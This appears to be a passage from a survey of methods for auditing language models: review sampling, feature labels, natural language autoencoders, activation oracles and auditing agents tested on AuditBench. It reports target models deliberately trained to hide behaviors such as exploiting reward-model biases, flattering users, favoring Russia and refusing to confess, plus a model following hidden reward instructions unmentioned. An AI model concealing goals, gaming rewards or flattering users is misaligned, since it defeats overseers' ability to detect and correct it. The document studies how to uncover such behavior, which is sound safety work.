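Patel and colleagues used this kind of selection on attribution graphs. One AI model labeled and grouped the features in 1,000 graphs, then another scored each graph from 1 to 10 on five criteria. These included whether the graph showed a hidden intermediate step and whether the mechanism would surprise a knowledgeable person. The researchers used the scores to choose 10 graphs to review themselves, and found two interesting.

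One graph came from a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North", for which the model predicted "Fork" as the next word. Features related to rivers were active even though the text hadn't mentioned water, and the model's longer continuation named a fork of the Flathead River. The other graph came from a sentence about a film winning an Academy Award, where the model had to predict the category after "Best". Groups of features for several award categories were active at once, which suggests that the model was processing them in parallel.

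The AI judge spared the researchers from reading all 1,000 graphs. They read ten, of which two were interesting, but nobody read the other 990, so it's unknown how many interesting graphs they missed. The two they found would be about a sixth of all the interesting graphs if 1 percent of the unread ones were interesting, and about two thirds if 0.1 percent were. The success rate among the ten is also uncertain, since two out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent.

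The researchers also filtered the candidate sentences before the AI judge evaluated any. They kept only sentences where the model's top prediction matched the real next word, and only a few percent of the candidates passed all their filters. This made sense for a demonstration, but an auditor who copied the procedure would discard every case where the model's top prediction was wrong.

### Checking what was rejected

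To estimate the misses, someone has to read a random sample of the rejected items. If the reviewer reads m of N rejected items and finds k problems among them, then

estimated misses = N × k / m

and recall is roughly the number already found divided by that number plus the estimated misses. Suppose Patel and colleagues had read 99 of their 990 rejected graphs and found one interesting. They would have estimated that they had missed ten, for a recall of 2/12, or 17 percent. At ten minutes per graph, the check would have taken about 16 hours.

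A check that finds nothing can still leave a lot of uncertainty. If none of the 99 graphs were interesting, as many as 28 of the 990 still could be, and recall could be as low as 7 percent. The uncertainty is greater for rarer problems. In the example with 10,000 transcripts, the detector leaves 8,993 unflagged, two of which contain a problem. A reviewer who read 300 of them would spend 25 hours and have only a 7 percent chance of seeing either one. If the reviewer found nothing, the unflagged transcripts could still plausibly include up to about 90 with a problem.

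Reviewers can improve the estimate by reading more of the items that scored just below the threshold, where misses may be more common. They then have to weight what they find. For example, if they read one in five of those items, each problem they find counts as five.

AI scores can also make a random sample more informative. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) treats human ratings as the thing to estimate and an AI judge's ratings as supporting measurements, and argues that the judge can be useful without agreeing closely with people. In the standard statistical version of this idea, n human reviews out of N items are worth as much as

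n / (1 − R²(1 − n/N))

reviews without the judge, where R² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's scores account for. If R² is 0.5, then 100 reviews out of 1,000 are worth about 182.

The gain almost disappears when problems are rare and false alarms are common. For the detector that produced 1,007 flags, R² is about 0.005, so 100 human reviews would be worth about 100.5. The detector is therefore quite useful for finding an example of the problem but adds almost nothing to this kind of estimate of how common the problem is.

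### How people read when problems are rare

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer recognizes every problem they see. Research on visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects, suggests that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one and 30 percent when only 1 percent of images did.

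Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1 percent of all the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. When six of the same radiologists later read all 100 cases in one session, with cancer in half of them, they missed 12 percent. Of the 15 cancers missed during normal screening, seven were found by all six radiologists.

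The comparison isn't perfect, because the radiologists knew that the later session was a study and that no patient's care depended on it. But Evans and colleagues point out that people would normally be expected to take more care with real patients, which should have produced the opposite result.

Signal detection theory separates two possible reasons for such misses. Let H be the share of real targets that a person reports, F the share of target-free items they wrongly report, and z the function that converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

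sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)  and  criterion = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's reluctance to say that one was present (their criterion) rose by about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items (their sensitivity) did not reliably change. The effect did not differ reliably between professionals and novices. Small studies tended to report larger effects, so the true average may be lower.

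The radiologists' results only partly fit this pattern. Their false alarm rate was 27 percent in the later session and 20 percent in normal work, which implies that their criterion was higher in normal work (about 0.16, compared with −0.28). But their sensitivity also seems to have been lower in normal work (about 1.4, compared with 1.8), which could be due to chance or to other differences between a clinic and a study.

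It is less clear that the effect applies to people reading transcripts. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each trial whether they had been right, perhaps because they were repeatedly told that nothing was there. Auditors seldom get such feedback. The paper also cites experiments in which people classified items one at a time without feedback and became more willing to apply a category as examples of it became rarer. Deciding whether a model was deceptive may be more like this kind of classification than like spotting a tumor. If so, an auditor who has read hundreds of harmless transcripts might start to see deception in minor inaccuracies.

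Of the 1,007 flags, 8 are real problems, or about 1 percent, as in the hospital. If the radiologists' results did carry over, a reviewer who missed 30 percent of the real problems would recognize between five and six of the eight, and the audit's recall would fall from 80 to 56 percent. A detector with fewer false alarms would save reading time and might also make the reviewer more likely to recognize the real problems it flagged.

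Giving people longer on each item may not help much. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed, including a forced delay before people could answer and live feedback on which parts of an image they had not looked at. Adding a second reader has had mixed results. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most missed rare targets to lapses of attention. An auditor might reduce these lapses with shorter sessions.

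Showing people more targets can help them find rare ones. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10 percent of the images. In one part of the experiment, they added 50 images in which a T appeared either every time or half the time, and gave feedback after each. The students then found more of the real targets, with no significant rise in false alarms. An audit could do something similar by mixing transcripts from model organisms into the reviewer's pile, which would also measure how many known problems the reviewer catches.

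However, the benefit depends on how closely the added images resemble the target. When people in a later experiment searched for both Ts and Os, the added images helped most with the letter that appeared in them more often. Examples of sabotage might therefore do little to help a reviewer notice flattery. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to reduce people's tendency to miss rare targets. Only bursts of common targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets was no more sensitive than having two people screen each case.

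### Dividing a fixed review budget

The item most likely to contain a problem isn't always the best one to read first. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should also depend on how much harm an error would do, whether a reviewer could do anything about it, and how much the review would cost. A simple way to combine these is

priority = chance of a problem × harm × chance that review helps / minutes of reading

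Suppose one transcript has a 60 percent chance of containing mild flattery and takes five minutes to read, while another has a 5 percent chance of containing sabotage and takes 20 minutes. If sabotage is 100 times as harmful and review is equally likely to help with both, reading the second transcript prevents about twice as much expected harm per minute, even though it would rank far lower by probability alone.

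In the paper's test, the two approaches nearly tied on one measure when reviewers could read 20 percent of the outputs. Ranking by review value did better on another measure across a range of review limits, but that result depends on the paper's assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can act on. An auditor would also have to guess at the harm, and can't prioritize a fault nobody has thought of. This is a reason to reserve some reading time for random outputs even when a good score is available.

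A simulation of errors in US food assistance payments gives some support for mixing methods. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) compared reviewing only the cases an AI system flagged with a combined approach that added ordinary review of unflagged cases. When the system caught 60 percent of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions met their target with flagged cases alone and 25 did with the combined approach. With perfect detection, these counts rose to 21 and 27, so the combined approach depended less on the quality of the detector. How many flagged errors reviewers corrected mattered about as much as how many the system detected. When the system detected 80 percent of errors but reviewers corrected only 60 percent of the real errors flagged to them, 17 jurisdictions met their target with flagged cases alone and 24 did with the combined approach.

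## Machine-written explanations of features, circuits and activations

Ranking and sampling reduce how much a person has to read, and AI models can also do some of the reading. They can label features, group the features in an attribution graph, and describe an activation in ordinary sentences. This usually costs far less than an expert's time, but the auditor must decide how much to trust the results.

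### Labels for single features

Automatic labeling dates from 2023, when Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. A neuron is a single number that a model computes inside a layer. The researchers showed GPT-4 passages that strongly activated a neuron, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the passages had in common.

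Another model, known as a simulator, read each description and some text and predicted how active the neuron would be on each token. The description's score was the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) report in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that only about 1,000 of the neurons, or roughly one in 300, had descriptions that scored 0.8 or higher. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short description would fit them well. Researchers have since applied the method to SAE features, which more often correspond to one concept.

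In recent work, Patel and colleagues use GPT-5 mini to label features. They give it five texts that strongly activated a feature, along with the output tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses, and it returns a name of up to five words and a short note. To test the labels, they gave a model one label and ten texts, five of which had activated the feature. The model identified the right texts 85 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

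A good score shows that a label fits the examples, but the label may still be of little use. Feldhus and Kopf warn that models often write overly broad descriptions, and that a high score may partly reflect the simulator's skill at guessing. Birardi and Paulo cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues, who found that labels can score about as well on a network with random weights as on a trained one. Such a network has learned nothing, so a good score can't show that a feature reflects something the model learned.

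A label based on short examples can also leave out what made a feature active. *ADAG* examined a random sample of neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Beyond the first three layers, the eight tokens before a neuron became active were not enough to explain why it did.

### Grouping the features in a graph

An attribution graph also needs someone to sort its features into supernodes. Patel and colleagues give this job to GPT-5 mini, which works in three phases:

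1. It reads the labels of the 50 most influential features, along with the prompt and the studied model's top predictions, and proposes named groups.
2. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50 and adds each one to a group or leaves it out.
3. It merges duplicate groups, moves misplaced features and drops groups that seem irrelevant.

This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features, and about 60 cents for one with around 585.

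The researchers compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a model read a description of a group and tried to pick out the only one of ten feature labels that belonged to it. The model succeeded 67 percent of the time for human-made groups and 81 to 83 percent of the time for automatic groups of similar size. In a second test, which used text samples instead of labels, it succeeded about 82 percent of the time for both kinds of group.

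These scores show that the automatic groups are coherent, but they are weaker evidence that the groups are as good as an expert's. An AI model also wrote the descriptions of the human groups, so the test did not use the names people had chosen. The wrong options came from features outside any group. People had left most features ungrouped, and some of those may have fitted the description just as well.

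The method did well on questions with a known intermediate step. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, half about US states and half about other countries. In 97 of them, the pipeline produced a group for the state or country that linked the city to the capital. It missed the relevant features in two others, and the remaining graph contained none. Suppressing these groups made the right answer less likely, and boosting them made it more likely.

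The pipeline did much worse on arithmetic. Earlier research had found that language models add numbers along two parallel paths, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the sum. The researchers ran the pipeline on about 200 addition problems, and only 12 of the 1,885 groups it produced had names that described any arithmetic mechanism. Most named a digit or symbol in the problem, and others had vague labels such as "digits and currency". Yet on a sample of the graphs for these problems, the groups scored 87 percent on the test with feature labels. An auditor who relied on the scores would not have known that the labels failed to describe how the model adds.

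The grouping instructions could also remove features that matter to an audit, because they tell GPT-5 mini to drop most groups that have no clear connection to the prompt or the answer. Dropping these groups makes a diagram about state capitals easier to read. But the feature for reward-model biases that Lindsey and colleagues found had no obvious connection to a request for a poem, so a pipeline with these instructions might well have dropped it.

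### Testing groups by changing the model

A group with a sensible label may play no part in producing the answer. Birardi and Paulo therefore designed a method, probe prompting, whose groups they could test by intervening in the model. An AI model first picks out the main concepts in a prompt and writes four or five related prompts, or probes. One probe for the Dallas question is "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas". Software records where each feature is most active in each probe, and fixed rules then assign the feature one of four roles:

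- responding to one particular word
- responding to a family of related words
- responding to a relation or context, with activity spread across the sentence
- promoting a word that the model is about to write

The method groups features that have the same role and name. On the Dallas graph, it put 458 of the 1,182 features into eight groups, with names such as "Texas" and "Say (Austin)". The whole process takes 14 to 24 minutes per prompt on one GPU. A person can trace every assignment back to a rule.

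For the test, the researchers suppressed the groups for one state, boosted those for another, and checked whether the model named the second state's capital. This worked for 73 percent of 2,450 pairs of states. It worked for only 0.7 percent with random features, matched for number and layer, and for 4 percent with features chosen only for their large influence on the output, so the labels provided information beyond influence. With Dallas as the target, the automatic groups worked for 40 of 49 states, compared with 38 for the human-annotated groups.

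The success rate was similar for book authors (78 percent) but lower for company founders (42 percent) and painters' first names (19 percent). All these figures are best cases, because the researchers tried seven combinations of groups for each pair and searched for a better strength when the standard one failed. They gave the random features the same advantages, so the comparison is still fair.

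It is less clear how well the method would work in an audit. Birardi and Paulo set the thresholds by hand and did not measure how much the results depend on them. They tested only two-step factual questions. The rules also discard any feature whose role or name varies too much between probes, but a feature that behaves unpredictably could be what an auditor is looking for.

ADAG, the system described in the paper of that name, groups features by their causes and effects across many related prompts. It calculates which earlier tokens made each feature active and which next tokens the feature made more or less likely. If a is how similar two features' causes are and c how similar their effects are, their overall similarity on a prompt is

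2ac / (a + c)

with negative values of a or c counted as 0. Two features that both respond to "Dallas" but push the word "Austin" in opposite directions have an overall similarity of 0, so they tend to end up in different groups. A person chooses the number of groups. AI models then write several candidate labels for each group, and simulators score them.

*ADAG* compared these labels with an expert's on eight groups that people had already selected. The AI labels scored about as well as the expert's at describing causes (0.77 against 0.78) and better at describing effects (0.81 against 0.65). The comparison favors the AI models because each AI score is the best of 20 attempts.

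A more practical test used a prompt that sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B to give dangerous medical advice. The user is in a hurry, has five pills left over and calls the model's earlier advice ridiculous. In one response, the model recommended taking all five at once. Without intervention, 28 percent of answers were harmful. When the researchers switched off a group labeled "pills safety redirect", the share rose to 88 percent, as one would expect from the label.

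Another group was labelled "unsafe pill advice framing", but switching it off raised the share of harmful answers to 56 percent. A reader would expect the opposite from the label, and only the intervention revealed that the label was misleading about the group's effect.

### How an NLA turns an activation into text

An NLA describes a single activation and needs neither features nor a graph. Its two parts are a verbalizer, which writes the text, and a reconstructor, which rebuilds the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build both from copies of the model under study.

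An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation from a middle layer in place of a word. The researchers therefore start with examples. They show Claude Opus 4.5 a passage of text and ask it to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" where the passage ends. The verbalizer learns to write this description from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to recover the activation from the description. The main training then repeats four steps:

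1. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes several explanations of it.
2. The reconstructor turns each explanation into a rebuilt activation ĥ.
3. Each explanation earns a reward based on the error ‖h − ĥ‖², with smaller errors earning more, and the verbalizer learns to write more like the best ones.
4. The reconstructor learns to rebuild the original activations from the new explanations.

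The initial examples bring the fraction of variance explained to about 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training roughly doubles it. The reward doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs without the initial examples, the explanations turned into gibberish even as reconstruction improved. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting style also helps keep the text readable. NLA explanations read like reports of a model's thoughts partly because Opus wrote the initial examples that way, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

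The explanations contain real information. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to guess a writer's age group or native language, or the period a book dates from. The model was usually more accurate when given NLA explanations of its own activations than when given the document itself. The activations apparently held information that the model did not use when asked directly.

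### Invented details

NLA explanations also contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe one that correctly identified a text's subject as Korean historical records but named a source, "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the text did not mention. This kind of error is typical, and broad themes and claims repeated at neighboring tokens are more reliable than isolated details.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured confabulation in four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or did not support between 76 and 93 percent of the claims in the explanations. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation called him Kristopher Ellis, then gave his last name as "Scott Gellell" and his full name as "Tracy Ellzell".

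A model that read only one of these explanations could pick the text's true continuation from ten options 97 to 99 percent of the time. Unsupported claims can also be true, since auditors use NLAs partly to learn things that the text doesn't mention. If a model internally represents a prompt as a possible test, a correct explanation of this would count as unsupported unless the text also revealed it. The share of unsupported claims therefore probably overstates how often NLAs are wrong about the model, but correcting it would require a record of what the model actually represents, which nobody has.

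The training method helps explain how useful text can contain so many false details. "Tracy Ellzell" is the wrong name, but it may still indicate to the reconstructor that the activation concerns a person's full name with a certain kind of spelling. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successful reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify the activation. The text can still describe the activation wrongly.

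Reconstruction can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues show that if all activations have length 1, the smallest average error that any reconstructor can achieve from an explanation z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that z could describe. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. An explanation that correctly says "horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, so the error stays at 2. The verbalizer would earn no more for this explanation than for one with no information at all.

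Researchers disagree about whether more training makes the false claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, while Lek and colleagues found that unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved in all three models they trained. Lek's team developed an alternative in which the reconstructor uses the explanation to remove noise from a corrupted copy of the activation. This method kept most of the gains in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims.

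Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims directly. After normal training, they added a short phase in which an AI judge rewarded claims that matched the text and penalized those that did not. This made the explanations substantially more accurate. When they had used the same kind of rewards and penalties throughout training, the NLA's explanations became vague. For a text about a Korean language event at Cornell, an ordinary NLA wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the vague one gave "likely university setting", which is correct but not much help.

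The judge could check only claims about the text and how it might continue. It ignored claims about the model's inner state, which are usually what auditors care about. Better accuracy on names and places may carry over to those claims, but this test couldn't measure that.

### Asking an activation a question

An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) insert one or more activations into a prompt and then add a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" They train the oracle on about a million examples, including yes-or-no questions, questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, and tasks where it predicts the words just before or after an activation.

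The researchers tested the oracles on models that had learned to keep secrets. One set of models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. It also did somewhat better at uncovering instructions that a model had received in code, at 59 percent against 52. But the oracles were often wrong, and they gave an answer even when they had little basis for one.

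An oracle saves reading time because its answer can be a single word, but the auditor has to know what to ask. For example, when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the NLA's text mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that anyone would have thought to ask an oracle about this. If someone had asked whether the model thought the user was Russian, the wording of the question alone could have led the oracle to answer yes.

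Rephrasing a question also changed the scores by as much as 10 percentage points when the same researchers trained their own oracles with a fairly basic method. One oracle, when asked about an answer on bypassing electronic locks, produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may also answer correctly by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activation. An auditor who already has the transcript would then learn nothing new. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about fictional people, then gave the oracle activations from prompts that contained only a person's name. The oracles for open models answered about 14 percent of questions correctly, compared with 5 percent for untrained ones. They could therefore recover some information that was not in the text, but not reliably.

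### Cost compared with human reading

Annotating 1,000 attribution graphs by Patel and colleagues' method costs about $50 to $600, or 5 to 60 cents each. Their own 1,000 graphs were heavily pruned, so the cost was probably near the lower end. A person would need 1,000 to 2,000 hours to do the same work, which would cost $50,000 to $100,000 at $50 an hour. But someone still has to read the finished diagrams. At ten minutes each, this would take 167 hours and cost far more than the automated annotation.

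| Method | What a person reads | Reported cost | Main known errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping by a language model (Patel and colleagues) | About eight named groups per graph | 5 to 60 cents per graph | Labels too coarse on arithmetic |
| Probe prompting (Birardi and Paulo) | Eight named groups for the Dallas graph | 14 to 24 minutes on one GPU per prompt | Drops features that vary between probes |
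| NLA (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | About 500 tokens per activation | About 576 GPU-hours for the main training on a mid-sized model | Invented details |
| Activation oracle (Karvonen and colleagues) | An answer to each question | 10 to 90 GPU-hours to train | Confident wrong guesses |

NLAs save the least reading time per token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run one on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. At that length, the NLA would produce about 5 million tokens of explanation. Auditors therefore have to choose which tokens to explain and risk choosing badly, as they do when choosing which graphs to read.

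To reduce reading time, Bazzani and Mossing tested averaging the activations over several neighboring tokens and explaining the average. With groups of 16 tokens and explanations of the same length, the explanations for a 1,000-token transcript would take about an hour and a half to read instead of 25 hours. The effect on accuracy depended on what they were looking for. A model's secret word showed up mostly at the start of its reply, so averaging over more tokens made it harder to find. When a model had invented a fact because a tool was broken, signs of the invention were spread across the made-up passage, so averaging helped until the groups became longer than the passage.

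More training doesn't always help either. In the same study, every test score improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the NLAs got worse at revealing how a model had solved a math problem, so an auditor can't choose an NLA by its reconstruction score alone.

### What to check before relying on a label

The easiest check is to compare a label with examples that the labeling model did not see. Ameisen and colleagues found the mistakes in arithmetic labels this way. For an NLA, a reviewer can check names and quotations against the transcript. If these are wrong, the reviewer should check whether the explanation's theme also appears at neighboring tokens before relying on that theme.

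A reconstruction score rates an explanation as a whole, so it can't replace checking individual claims. An explanation with five true sentences and one crucial false one could still score well. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) instead judges each claim separately, by whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it.

Testing a claim about what caused a model's behavior requires an experiment. In one test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but hidden instructions implied that even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's text did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in that text and used the reconstructor to convert the edit into a change in the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same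 kind, which suggests that the text had described a real cause of the model's answers.

A failed experiment is harder to interpret. In a similar test, the researchers tried to make the model end a rhyme with "mouse" instead of "rabbit", and succeeded only about half the time. They suggest that the plan may have been spread over several tokens or stored mainly in another layer. An auditor who gets a negative result may therefore have to repeat the experiment at other tokens or layers before rejecting the explanation.

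For graphs, the reviewer should also look at what the software left out. Probe prompting left more than 700 of the Dallas graph's features outside its eight groups. A reviewer wouldn't read all of them but could sample a few, starting with the most influential.

### Whether readable text earns the trust it invites

A sentence like "the model is trying to avoid detection" is much easier to believe than a list of active features, because it sounds like testimony. Šekrst and Geld compare NLA explanations to people's accounts of their own motives, which psychologists have found can differ from what drove their behavior. *Would this change your answer?* calls its own AI system's explanations "often compelling" but does not treat them as ground truth. It judges them by whether they help predict how a model will respond to an edited prompt. Bazzani and Mossing report that several interpretability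 tools, including NLAs, helped no more with such predictions than the transcript alone.

That result concerns one use of NLAs, and they may still be good at suggesting where to look. But it means an auditor shouldn't accept an NLA's explanation of why a model acted as it did just because it makes sense. Experts in the DECODE study sometimes misjudged a feature after reading its summary first, so experience doesn't fully protect against this mistake.

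Making the text easier to read could make the problem worse. The three conflicting names for the singer are a sign that the NLA was guessing. A model asked to tidy up the explanation might keep only one name, leaving a clear, specific and false statement. Reviewers who work from cleaned-up text should therefore be able to open the original explanation, and preferably compare several explanations of the same activation.

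## AI agents that carry out the audit

An auditing agent decides what to investigate next, which a person would otherwise have to do even with a labeled graph or an NLA explanation. The agent is a language model running in a loop, with software that lets it send messages to the target (the model under audit) and call other tools. In each round, it questions the target or runs a tool, then uses the result to form or test a hypothesis. It stops when it judges that it has investigated enough or when its budget runs out, then reports what it found.

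The agent that Sheshadri and colleagues built for AuditBench keeps a log of its observations and a list of behaviors it suspects. One of its targets had learned to argue against AI regulation when discussing particular laws. When the agent succeeded using an SAE, it started from a list of features active on 50 general prompts. Several concerned AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent guessed that the target had unusual views on regulation. It then asked about AI policy until the bias became clear.

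Auditing agents began as tools for explaining parts of a network. FIND, a benchmark from 2023, tested whether language models could work out what an unknown function does by trying different inputs. MAIA, which Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues presented in 2024, ran experiments on components of image models, for example to learn what a neuron responds to. Newer agents can choose among probes, SAEs and other interpretability methods as they go, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

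More freedom to experiment doesn't always lead to better explanations. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compared an agent with a simpler system that had only one attempt at reproducing human researchers' circuit analyses. The agent made an average of 14.2 tool calls per component but did only about as well as the simpler system.

### Running many agents at once

In July 2025, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tested an investigator agent on the game that Marks and colleagues had given to human teams, in which a model hides that it exploits biases in reward models. Under realistic conditions, the agent won 13 percent of the time. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. An agent that notices the target's habit of recommending bottled water too often could spend the rest of its investigation on that habit without looking for what it has in common with the target's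 other habits.

The researchers then ran many agents in parallel and had an outer agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 percent. More time does little to help an agent that has committed to a wrong idea, because it keeps pursuing that idea, but a fresh start gives it another chance to begin with a better one. Language models choose their words partly at random, so agents with identical instructions can ask different opening questions and reach different theories. The outer agent can compare these theories before committing to any of them.

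If each run had an independent 13 percent chance of success, at least one of four runs would succeed 43 percent of the time, and at least one of ten would succeed 75 percent of the time. But the outer agent also has to recognize the right answer. With ten independent runs, a final success rate of 42 percent would mean that it chose the right answer in only 56 percent of the cases where at least one run had found it. Agents built on the same model probably tend to miss the same things, in which case adding runs helps less than it would if the runs were independent.

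Both success rates may be lower on other models, because the researchers developed and tested the agent on the same game. They also warn that agents sometimes fail in ways a person wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation. A tool that helps an agent may therefore be less useful to a human auditor, and vice versa.

Bricken and colleagues built two other agents. One writes and runs tests for a behavior that a researcher specifies. In 88 percent of runs, its tests distinguished a model with the behavior from one without it. Most of its failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviors. This agent saves people work when they already know what they want to measure.

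The other is a red-teaming agent, which looks for unspecified problems by holding hundreds of conversations with the target in parallel. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviors, though with only ten behaviors the true rate could be from about 35 to 93 percent. It also found unplanted behavior in Claude 4, including a tendency to drift into spiritual language, known as the "spiritual bliss" state. However, its broad search produces many possibly worrying transcripts that a person has to review, so much of the human time saved on eliciting behavior goes into judging it.

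### Agents with natural language autoencoders

Bricken's investigator relied heavily on searching the target's training data, which an outside auditor may not have. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an agent could use a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to win a version of the same game without that data. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that agents won 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

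To win, an agent had to establish that the target knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. In a typical successful run, the agent got the target to show a habit, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and then read the NLA's explanations of the response. Some of these described the habit as a case of "known reward model biases". The NLA mainly helped agents connect a habit they had already seen to the reason for it, and did not help them find significantly more habits.

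SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the test. They revealed features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but no feature for the general idea of reward-model bias. The researchers had trained both the SAE and the NLA on general text that did not include the documents about the invented Oxford paper, but the NLA started as a copy of the target, so it already contained some information about the paper.

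The researchers also had an advantage that an auditor of an unfamiliar model would lack, because they trained the NLA on a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model biases. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned particular habits but never the underlying idea. The grading may also have favored NLAs somewhat, because the researchers added a rule that gave credit for evidence from the model's internals, which they say the earlier grader had undervalued.

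Agents that could search only the pretraining data, the large body of text a model learns from first, did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents seemed to assume that misbehavior comes from later stages of training, so when they had data from those stages, they mostly searched there. With only the pretraining data, they often searched for "reward model" and found the documents about the invented paper almost immediately. In that case, the NLA didn't help and was almost a distraction.

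The 12 to 15 percent in this test isn't comparable to the 13 percent that Bricken's single agent achieved, because the later test used a different auditor model, different software and different grading rules.

### AuditBench

One game with one target can't show which tools work in general. AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in February 2026, has 56 targets built from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted every behavior in two ways, using either example conversations that demonstrate it or synthetic documents that describe it. They then used one of two methods to train each target not to confess. The stronger method also showed the targets confessions by another model playing the same role, as examples of what to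 avoid.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that targets trained on documents admitted their behavior on about 51 percent of test prompts before they were trained against confession, and on about 2 percent after the stronger version of that training.

The researchers tested 13 tool configurations, running each one 16 times on each of 56 targets, for 11,648 runs. In each run, the agent wrote about 25,000 tokens and then gave ten guesses about the hidden behavior. A person would need about 75 minutes to read the output of one run, and more than seven years of full-time work to read all of it. With 896 runs per configuration, the margin of error on a success rate is about 3 percentage points if the runs are independent.

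| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | What they do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent asks questions and can set the target's instructions | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | The helper writes up to 100 text openings, which the target continues outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | The target writes the user's next message in up to 100 conversations | 53.2% |
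| Prefilling with a helper model | The helper writes the first words of up to 100 answers, and the target finishes them | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | The agent writes each prompt itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of 50 transcripts | Another agent has already questioned the target | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Software pushes the target's activations toward those of honest answers | 22.3% |

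The three best configurations needed no access to the target's internals. They did much better than the same techniques without a helper model, so the gain came from generating many varied prompts at once. For example, one target gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treated everyone else normally, and the agent rarely discovered this through chat. With user sampling, in which the target writes the user's side of conversations, it often produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different companies, and found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of this target and 14 of 16 on another.

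The effect of the five white-box tools depended on how the target was trained. Among targets with the weaker protection against confession, the average success rate for those trained on documents rose from 40.2 percent with chat alone to 46.9 percent with a white-box tool, while the rate for those trained on conversations hardly changed. Among targets with the stronger protection, white-box tools lowered the average by 3.5 points for those trained on documents and 3.8 points for those trained on conversations.

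White-box tools were very useful for some behaviors. On one target that argued against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two helper-model tools, so internal access was not essential even for this target.

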